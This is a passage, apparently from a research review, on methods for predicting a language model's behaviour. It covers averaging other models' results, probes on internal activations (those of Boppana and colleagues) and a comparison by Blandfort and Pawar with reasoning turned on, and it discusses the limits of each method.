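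Predicting a model's behaviour from the average of other models' behaviour requires no data from the model itself. But someone has to run the other models on the same tests first, and the average predicts only how often the model will do something, not what it will do in a particular case.

When one of these methods succeeds, it shows that the computation and information it used were enough, but a failure doesn't show that more was necessary, since a better method might have worked. For instance, Boppana and colleagues' simplest probes read the internal numbers for one token at a time and did little better than chance, while their successful probe combined the numbers for all the tokens so far.

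The tests of early answers also used questions with only a few options, so their results may not carry over to whole proofs or computer programs.

Testing whether a model takes more computation to predict when it reasons for longer would require varying the length of its reasoning and measuring how much computation a predictor needs to reach the same accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar made a related comparison by turning reasoning on in three of their models. The average of other models' behaviour then became a slightly less accurate predictor, but they tested only brief reasoning and didn't measure how much computation would have restored the accuracy.
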